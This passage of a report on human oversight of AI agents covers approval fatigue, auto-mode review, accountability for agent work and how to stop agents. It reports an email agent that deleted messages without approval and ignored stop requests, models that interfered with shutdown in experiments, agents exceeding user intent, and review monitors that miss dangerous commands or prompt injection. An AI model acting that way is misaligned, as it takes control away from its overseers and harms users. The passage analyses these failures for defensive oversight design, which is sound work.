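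The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Combined with the approval rules, this means human approval serves mainly to stop an agent from straying from a low-risk task into a high-risk one. The refund company could reasonably argue that small, capped refunds are low-risk, but it would struggle to argue that giving an agent unlimited access to its bank account is. The agencies want organisations to test regularly whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human approval.

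### How people use the choice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could examine only individual tool calls on its public API, which other organisations use to build the models into their own products.

In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic's interpretation is that new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

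That interpretation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some of the increase may reflect people changing that setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Interruptions don't necessarily catch mistakes, either. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study didn't measure how many mistakes either group caught.

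Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify them. A human appeared to be in the loop in 73% of the calls, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. "In the loop" here includes any apparent human involvement, so it is looser than the British cyber centre's definition. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. However, some customers may also review results later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

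Both percentages are shares of tool calls, not of agents or customers, so an agent that makes 1,000 small edits counts 1,000 times. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. The study also found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, so people may be checking less often when mistakes are harder to see.

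### How many mistakes do approvers catch?

Anthropic's description of auto mode reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Both figures exclude actions that a setting allows without a prompt. They are also weak evidence of whether approval catches mistakes, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The August post also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that people read some requests, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

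A better way to measure detection is to plant a mistake. For the August post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so an engineer protecting a live system might do better.

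Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking hard enough for evidence against it, is a different problem and can affect someone who sees only one request. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any warning. People who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't expose the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it. The finance controller would make a similar mistake if she confirmed that a customer exists and that the refund is below the limit, but didn't compare the refund with the price agreed.

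*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a good approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, its goals and what it has already done. Current interfaces don't give approvers enough support to do this. Attackers can also make approval harder, and the Singapore Consensus describes research at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear approvers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

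*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to proceed without a prompt. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. One prompt was for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. These reports can't be used to measure how often review succeeds, because people don't file a report when an approver catches the problem.

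Yan's experiment gives a more encouraging figure for people without a software background. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 everyday actions, such as spending money and sending messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second had a model review each action, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence. The abstract's figures imply that the group approving each action blocked about 60% of those seven actions, compared with about 54% with model review and 40% with standing rules.

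The 60% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, described in plain language, and more than a third were excessive. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one bad command among many ordinary ones. Real approvers probably face conditions closer to Anthropic's, since a useful agent is right most of the time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, as both of these experiments did.

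The poor result for standing rules is surprising, because the rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The rules also didn't reliably reduce the total time participants spent, including the time to set them. The experiment compared whole designs, so it can't show why people who had written their own rules approved more, but it is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts automatically make people more careful.

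### Does a second model do better?

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's experiment, or 89%. In August the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that auto mode would not have prevented the action in the other 11% of cases. That 11% is a share of the planted commands, not of sessions or of all the agent's actions. The human testers had refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

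Anthropic's earlier description of auto mode gives results for harder cases. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what an employee wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to some code), the model took this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

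The refund agent's reviewer could make the same mistake and read "Refund everyone we overcharged" as authorising refunds for last year as well, when the support manager meant only the recent pricing error. A fixed date limit on refunds would prevent this.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that agreed to share data.

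The outside tests that Anthropic reports were run by firms working with it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the retest used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This seems to be mostly due to the models themselves, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks turned off.

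Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts any version could stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second package before running some tests. The second package steals the data, but downloading it looks like normal work. Yan's model-review group provides some independent evidence about this form of approval, but not about Anthropic's product. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

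One response to hidden effects is to judge a command by what it does instead of how it reads. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes asking for approval before a command's effects become permanent, with a snapshot that lets the system return to its earlier state. This suits work on files, but a snapshot can't undo a refund once the bank has the money, so the company would have to hold payments in a queue until the approver has finished.

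Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic has therefore chosen the approver for users who never change the setting. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it conceded in its earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

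### Can approval make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies have two faults. First, people generally can't do the checking the policies require. Second, the promise of a human check gives agencies a reason to adopt algorithms they might otherwise have had to reject. The human overseer can then take the blame for the system's faults, while the agency and the vendor avoid it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

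Green was writing about algorithms that advise officials, but his argument applies at least as well to agents, which produce more decisions and leave less time for each. If the refund company tells its auditors that a person approves every payment, that will sound reassuring even if the finance controller catches only one wrong refund in seven. The company might then give the agent more access than it would give an unsupervised one, in which case requiring approval would have increased the risk. The experiments support Green's first point for approvers who see many similar requests with little information. But people can sometimes check an agent, since Yan's participants caught more than half of the excessive actions when each action needed their approval.

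The main reply is that organisations should review fewer actions more carefully and make it easy for people to interrupt. In its February study, Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would judge oversight by whether people can monitor the agent and step in when it matters. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions. Still, its results from the planted-command experiment support the conclusion, as does the way people seem to scrutinise plans more than single commands.

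Interrupting an agent can help when it works for 40 minutes on a document that someone can restore, because a person has time to notice a problem. A refund, however, may leave the company within seconds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a person whom the software consults after an irreversible action has been notified but has no control over it. Large or irreversible actions therefore still need approval in advance, and interruption is more useful for long tasks that people can reverse.

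Targeted review makes Green's demand for evidence easier to meet, but it doesn't answer him by itself, because a company could use it as an empty assurance too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, the time and mental effort they take, and how well the system recovers, instead of just confirming that an approval button exists. The refund company could add a few deliberately wrong refunds to the controller's queue, with the payment tool set never to pay them, and count how many she refuses.

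### Reviewing 1,000 refunds or 100

Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 refunds and 20 are wrong. Eight of the wrong ones are among the 100 largest, which are all above the €200 approval threshold. These figures and the catch rates that follow are assumed for illustration.

| | Review all 1,000 | Review the 100 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds among those reviewed | 20 | 8 |
| Share of these that the controller catches | 30% | 75% |
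| Wrong refunds caught | 6 | 6 |
| Large ones among those caught | 2.4 on average | 6 |
| Wrong refunds that go out | 14 | 14 |

Both approaches catch six wrong refunds, but reviewing only the 100 largest takes a tenth of the work if each check takes the same time. The controller could spend three times as long on each refund and still do less than a third of the work. If a wrong large refund costs the company €300 and a wrong small one €40, reviewing the 100 largest also saves more money, €1,800 compared with about €860 for reviewing everything.

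The result depends heavily on the controller catching 75% of the errors among the large refunds. If she still caught only 30%, she would find two or three and save about €720, less than if she had reviewed everything. She would need to catch about 36% to save as much money, and 75% to catch as many errors. Yan's standing-rule group suggests that a shorter queue may not produce that improvement by itself. A screen that shows the agreed price next to the refund would probably help more, and she could use the planted refunds to check whether it did.

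Size is a useful guide to which refunds to check in this example because 8% of the large refunds are wrong, compared with 1.3% of the small ones. If the errors were spread evenly, the 100 largest refunds would contain only two, and a controller who catches 75% of errors would catch one or two of them. The company would then do better to choose refunds by another sign of trouble, such as a contract that changed during the period of the pricing error.

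Twelve wrong small refunds still go out under the targeted approach, at a cost of €480. A payment tool that checks amounts against the billing records would stop many of these. But if the billing records contain the wrong price, the tool will let the same mistake through every time. To find that kind of error, someone has to compare a few small refunds with the customers' contracts.

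## Who owns work that an agent has done?

If the billing records contain the wrong price, the company may not discover the refund agent's mistakes until a customer complains months later. It will then want to know who owned those refunds. "Owner" could mean the person the company assigned the work to, whoever did it, the person who accepted the result, or the person who has to answer for it now. An employee who works alone often fills most of these roles, so offices rarely need to separate them, but an agent that does the work can't also answer for it.

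| Role | Refund company | Patch to the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned the work | Support manager | Often nobody, since contributors choose their own work |
| Did the work | Refund agent | The contributor, a coding assistant, or both |
| Accepts the result | Support manager, after checking a sample | The maintainer who takes the patch |
| Answers for it later | System owner | The person who signed and submitted it |

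The roles also differ in how long they last. The support manager's assignment ends when the refunds are finished, and he accepts them on a single day. The duty to answer for them continues as long as a customer can complain. If the system owner leaves in June and a complaint arrives in September, the company needs a successor who knows about the refunds.

### Signing for code in the Linux kernel

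The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the clearest written divisions of these roles. Contributors send proposed code changes, called patches, to maintainers, who look after particular parts of the kernel and decide which patches to accept. A contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* allows only humans to sign off on patches. The person who submits a patch must review all AI-generated code in it, check the licensing, sign the patch and take full responsibility for it. An assistant may do most of the remaining work. If it looks for bugs, it must try to reproduce any it finds, write and test a fix, and list whatever it couldn't test. It must then leave the result for a person to review, and it may never send anything itself.

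The signature certifies where the code came from, not that it works. A companion page, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, also requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patches without a detailed review. Maintainers can test this by asking questions about the code, which someone who signed it without reading it will struggle to answer.

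The kernel's developers have had more trouble recording who did the work. The policy's original version, which appeared with Linux 7.0 in 2026, called for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and the model. In July the developer Jeff Layton proposed removing the tag, arguing that compliance was patchy, that the tag gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Pinchart (2026), another developer, replied on the mailing list that the companion guidelines still called for disclosure.

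Later that month Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated a milder patch, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. It shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches. Although he was technically able to apply the change himself, he was nervous about doing so because he didn't think it was his role to set such a policy.

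The kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the tag at their annual summit on 8 October. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the news site LWN found the tag on 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%. One maintainer at the summit guessed that roughly 90% of contributors use language models. By early November the tag had disappeared from the published policy.

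The Linux project still expects contributors to be open about their AI tools, although they no longer have a standard label that software could count. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* explains that the companion guidelines were to stay unchanged. These tell contributors to describe which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected, and how they tested it. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore goes a little too far.

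Pinchart objected that people can learn from a policy what is expected of them, even if some ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that he expects contributors to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. Torvalds's position is enough to settle who is responsible for a patch, because the person who signs it is. Pinchart has the better argument about whether to accept a patch, since a maintainer may want extra tests for code that an agent wrote. But a tag on one change in ten was little help with that decision, because a maintainer could conclude nothing from a missing tag.

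Torvalds's own patches that month show the roles in practice. According to Slashdot's summary of press reports, he used Claude Code to write a change to how the kernel reads files. Under his direction, the assistant wrote the code and tests and reviewed the code, while he measured the speed. Independent reviewers then found a fault that the assistant's review and Torvalds's measurements had apparently missed. It was a race condition, which appears only when simultaneous operations happen in an unlucky order. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same problem before.

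### Delegating an issue in a work tracker

Most companies assign work through a tracker, a program that keeps a record, usually called an issue, for each piece of work. Linear, a tracker for software teams, lets a user delegate an issue to an agent while a person remains its assignee and stays responsible for it. The assignee and the agent appear in separate fields, so the record shows that the task still belongs to a person.

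Naming an assignee doesn't identify who accepted the work or who answers for it. Suppose the support manager delegates 30 issues to the refund agent on Monday and closes them on Tuesday after reading the agent's summaries. His name is on all 30, but the tracker doesn't show whether he checked a single payment. The system owner will have to answer for the issues but isn't named on any of them. The company could add two fields, one for who accepted the work and what they checked, and one for who answers for it after the issue closes.

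### Accepting work faster than people can review it

Programmers usually accept work by merging a pull request, a proposal to add a change to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company with a mandate to double output. Pull requests rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

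Before the change, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests, and 11 went unreviewed. With 2.09 times as many pull requests and a review rate of 68%, people would review about 142 and 67 would go unreviewed. By this rough calculation, people reviewed 60% more pull requests than before, but the number of unreviewed ones grew sixfold.

The share of pull requests that developers merged hardly changed, and AI-authored ones merged at the same rate as others after the researchers adjusted for author, month and size. So the company kept accepting the work, and the extra output didn't pile up unmerged. But the merge rate can't show that the work was equally good, because the company had changed how it accepted work, as He and colleagues point out. If a teacher hands half the marking to a colleague and the pass rate stays at 80%, the students may have done equally well, or the colleague may be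 more lenient.

Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they reflect what happened after acceptance. The study estimates that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that developers weren't accepting a lot more obviously broken code relative to their output. But reverts don't capture faults that nobody notices or that a team repairs with a new change. The study also found that AI-authored pull requests were less likely than others to be reverts, which describes what people used AI to write. It doesn't show whether developers later undid AI-written code less often.

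When people reviewed AI-authored work, they seem to have taken it seriously. AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments after the mandate and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. The main problem was how much work bypassed human reviewers.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The typical rate for those with AI use was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024,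 before coding agents were in use, so some of them already worked with little review.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, although those from four of the five agents received more comments. The paper suggests the agents' changes may have been narrower. That would fit the slower merging at He and colleagues' company, where AI-authored changes were about 56% larger than others.

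In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied, 67.5% of the pull requests that people made with AI came from contributors with no ownership of the code they were changing. Most pull requests made with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little ownership were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members, while for human-only work the pattern was reversed. Small, simple tasks might explain some of this, but it is still worrying because someone with no history in a project is less likely to be around to answer for the code when a fault appears a year later.

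One remedy is to require a more experienced person to accept the work. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed the account, including how far AI had contributed to the outages, so it is unclear whether the rule is company policy.

Senior sign-off is useful because the person who accepts the change knows the system better than the person who submits it. But it depends on senior engineers having time to review. If a senior engineer reviews 20 changes a week at half an hour each and agents double the number of changes, her reviews will take 20 hours instead of ten. Unless the company gives her the extra ten hours, she will have to review each change in half the time or leave some waiting.

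The support manager at the refund company has a similar problem. In the earlier illustration, 14 of the 994 payments were wrong. If he checks 50 at random, he has about a 51% chance of picking at least one of the wrong ones. Checking 100 raises this to about 77%, and checking 200 to about 96%. These figures assume that he recognises a wrong refund, which he won't if he compares it with the same faulty billing records the agent used. A small sample with no errors is therefore weak grounds for accepting the whole batch.

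### Who decides and who has to explain

*From Tool to Agent*, which described people answering for decisions that software had made, is based on interviews with 16 American workers. Six were physicians, five were bank employees and five were in a group the study called "management", which ranged from crew members at a chain to a recruiting director. All had used an AI system at work for at least three months. The interviews took place at their workplaces, lasted about an hour and a half each and included a demonstration of the system.

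The researchers sorted what people told them into 102 recurring themes. A second person independently classified part of the material and agreed closely with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers then compared who made each decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it, and who suffered if it went wrong, and found three arrangements.

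The physicians still made the final decisions and needed help checking the AI's suggestions. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a poor scan, or a patient unlike those in its training data, made it less reliable. Experienced physicians wanted brief signals to compare with their own judgement, while trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from.

At the banks, software approved or denied loans and employees told the customers. One banker explained, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Employees needed reasons to give customers, and some idea of what a customer could change to get a different answer. They also wanted a way to add context the software had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster. Without these, they had to defend decisions they couldn't understand or correct.

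In the management group, software assigned shifts and tasks, or made recommendations that colleagues were expected to follow. One crew member wondered why the same colleague always got the same station. A single explanation was little help, because he needed to see the criteria and the pattern over several weeks. Workers also missed the conversations where they used to ask managers questions and negotiate exceptions. The recruiting director described the pressure to go along with the software: "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team."

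The sample is small, and each arrangement came from a single line of work, so the study can't separate the effect of the arrangement from the differences between hospitals and banks. Some of the systems may also have been simple rule-based programs, very different from current agents. Neither limitation much affects the study's most useful finding, which is that people asked for different kinds of help depending on whether they could change the decision. "Give the worker an explanation" is therefore too vague a requirement.

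### The moral crumple zone

At its worst, the bank employees' position is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares a person near an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the person takes the blame despite having had little control, and the technology keeps its good reputation. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open while an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close the valve, yet much of the early blame fell on the operators.

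Like Green's argument about human overseers, this suggests that the rule "the human takes full responsibility" can suit everyone except that human. For example, a manager who sets an impossible pace can blame the person who signed the form.

Somebody has to check the work, and a named owner may be the only one with a reason to do it. If the support manager, the system owner and the vendor share responsibility for the refunds, each can assume that another has checked them, and the software faces no consequences for its mistakes. Removing the name would protect one person from unfair blame, but nobody would then be obliged to make sure that customers are treated properly.

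This is a good reply when the owner can act on what they find. Let *p* be the chance that a check reveals a fault the owner can still correct, *L* the harm the fault would otherwise do them, and *c* the time and effort of checking. Checking is worthwhile for the owner if *p·L* is greater than *c*. Naming an owner raises *L*. But for the banker who can't see the reasons for a denial or change the decision, *p* is zero, so more blame would make the job worse without making checking worthwhile.

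The reply works less well for the recruiting director. He can see the recommendation and reject it, but he has to defend his decision to colleagues only when he rejects it. Someone in his position may be formally accountable and still find it safest not to check the recommendation closely. Naming an owner gives that person a reason to check only if the organisation is as willing to question them for accepting a recommendation as for rejecting one.

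By this standard, the kernel's rule is mostly fair. A contributor can read the code, test it, ask for help or decide not to send it, and the maintainer can still refuse it. The same rule would be much less fair to an employee whose manager demands twice as many patches and allows no extra time for reading them. The employee would still have the formal right to hold a patch back, but would miss the target by doing so, so the manager who set the pace should also answer for the patches.

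The system owner's role at the refund company is reasonable only if it comes with some control. The owner needs access to the customers' contracts, to find errors that don't show in the billing records. They also need time to investigate, and the right to refuse to put the agent into service until someone has corrected the prices. If they suspect during a run that the prices are wrong, they need a way to halt the payments without waiting for proof.

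## Who can stop an agent, and what does the stop reach?

The system owner will rarely be the first to suspect that the refund agent has gone wrong. A customer might complain to the support desk, or the on-call engineer might notice at 2 a.m. that payments are going out too fast. Someone then has to decide whether to halt the agent, and the control they use may not stop everything the agent has started.

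In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) asks four questions about stopping any machine: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. Perez, a law professor, thinks talk of a "kill switch" draws attention to the first question and away from the other three.

### Escalators, chemical plants and trains

Perez's simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. The danger is visible, stopping is usually safe, and anyone may press the button without permission, but people can still fail to press it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the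 marked button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. That is encouraging, though one accident isn't enough to show that the campaign worked. Trained people also fail to stop when they should. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project which found that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although their rules require them to do so and try again.

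A chemical plant is harder to stop safely because the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material. An abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, and fewer people have the authority to start a shutdown. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one.

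Stopping the refund agent usually does little harm, because a needless stop only makes customers wait. The risk is greater when the agent has sent a payment but not yet recorded it. If an engineer ends the program then, the customer has the money but the billing records still show an overcharge, so the agent may pay again when it next runs. A safer sequence is to block new payments, wait for confirmations of the ones in progress, and then end the program.

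The company could split the authority the same way. Anyone in support or finance could press a button that blocks new payments, since that does little harm if they're wrong. Only the engineer or the system owner could shut down the whole system.

Perez's third case is the railway, where stopping one train affects others. On current trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, and the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. This design is sensible, but passengers may not know about it. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm. It worked, but they saw little or no response and no one told them it had worked, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Similarly, someone in support who reports a faulty refund needs to know whether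 they have stopped the agent or only sent a message to the engineer.

Stopping an AI agent can involve all these difficulties. It may require steps in a particular order and the cooperation of several companies, and bystanders may not see the danger. In controlled experiments, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is a good reason to put the controls where the agent can't change them.

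### An email agent that kept deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent she had connected to her email, had started deleting messages without her approval. She had told it to suggest which messages to delete and wait for her to approve. She sent it messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and stopped it there.

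Yue had full authority over the agent, the mailbox and the computer because they were all hers. She could see what was going wrong and wanted it to stop, but from her phone she could only send the agent messages. The model can't process a new message until the next round of its loop, and even then it may not act on it.

An agent that takes commands through the conversation can also obey the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges after a stranger posing as its owner told it to. A stop control should therefore work outside the model and check who is using it, at least when the stop could do damage. The button that blocks new refunds could accept any employee's login, but a command to shut down the servers should require the engineer's login.

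### Six places to stop an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can stop an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. A company that uses agents deals with logins and network settings and seldom with processors, so its list is slightly different. The table applies Perez's approach to the places on that list.

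| Where the stop acts | Who usually controls it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Anyone who can send the agent a message | Everything, if the model doesn't comply |
| The program that runs the agent | The company, or the vendor if it hosts the agent | Helpers in separate programs, and actions already requested |
| Credentials | The system owner and whoever runs the service that accepts them | The agent itself, with any other access it has |
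| Network access | The company's network or cloud administrators | Work on the same machine, and jobs that outside services have accepted |
| The provider's model | The model provider, sometimes through a vendor | The program, including tool calls the model has already made |
| The cloud servers | The cloud company and the customer's administrators | Copies on other servers, and jobs that outside services have accepted |

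If the refund agent has started two helpers as separate programs, they may keep running after someone ends the agent's own program, which is what most people mean by stopping an agent. Many companies also use software that automatically restarts any program that crashes. It may treat a deliberate stop as a crash, so the engineer has to turn off the automatic restart too.

Revoking credentials is probably the best first step for the refund company, because every payment has to go through the payment system, whichever helper requests it. The agent can still read records and write messages, but it can't pay anyone. Perez warns that an agent that loses one tool may retry, substitute another tool or find a different route, so revocation works only if the company knows every route to its money. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 told organisations to count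 API keys, remote-login keys and open sessions as part of the damage an agent could do. If an engineer changes a password but leaves a session open, the agent may still be able to act through that session.

The NCSC also recommends short-lived credentials, so that an agent stops by default when nobody acts. Railways used a similar default in the nineteenth century. Crews placed small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next train, and a driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, the driver had to treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal. Automatically renewing the refund agent's credentials every few minutes would give little protection by itself, because the renewals would continue all night. Renewal should depend on a check, such as whether the day's refunds still match the billing records.

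Cutting network access separates the agent from the model, the payment system and everything else it can't reach locally. The NCSC says organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, including by restricting its network access and its communication with the servers that run the model. It also wants organisations to run the agent, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible, which makes it easier to cut off the agent while keeping the logs and the engineer's own access intact.

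A model provider can refuse an agent's requests, which prevents any new decisions by that provider's model. The refund agent's program would keep running, though, and would finish any payment the model had already requested. It might also switch to another provider's model if someone has configured a backup. Shutting down the cloud servers stops the program too, but a copy may exist on other servers. Perez points out that cutting the power can corrupt the logs people need to work out what happened.

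None of these controls can recover money that has already been paid out. They work better together and in the right order. At the refund company, the engineer could first revoke the payment credentials, then end the agent and its helpers, and finally block the network connection in case anything is still running. This follows the NCSC's advice not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, because revoking credentials and blocking the connection both happen outside them.

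### Should the vendor or the customer hold the control?

IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should use the kill switch when AI is part of a company's business software, as it is at the refund company.

The people it interviewed mostly favour local control. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security says a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and advises companies to control their own agents and to detect and block other people's. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert suggests that companies list every agent, give each its own identity, and sort them into small groups whose access can be revoked through the company's existing cloud platform. Both men work for security companies that could profit from this approach, but they are right that a company knows its own work best. A vendor can't tell whether 300 refunds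 in an hour are a fault or the company correcting a pricing error.

The vendor has a better view of faults in the product. If an update makes the agent miscalculate discounts, dozens of customers may each see a few odd payments, while the vendor can see the pattern across all of them. Perez observes that companies such as banks and hospitals often notice harm before the model's provider does, but they can't inspect the model and have to rely on the provider's account of it. These companies can suspend their own use but have no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

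The vendor's control can also cut off more users than necessary. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Customers may lose an essential service because of a problem that doesn't affect them. The vendor also has a financial reason to keep a product running, and a customer under pressure to finish its refunds may have one too.

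I think the customer and the vendor should each be able to stop an agent. The customer should always be able to cut off the agent's access to its money and data without the vendor's help, because the customer bears the losses while it waits for the vendor to respond. This is difficult if the vendor both hosts the agent and stores the credentials. In that case, the refund company should arrange a way to block the agent's payments directly through its card processor, so that it doesn't depend on the vendor's website working in an emergency. The vendor should be able to stop a faulty release for all its customers, and should tell them what it has stopped and what may still be running.

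### The Hugging Face intrusion

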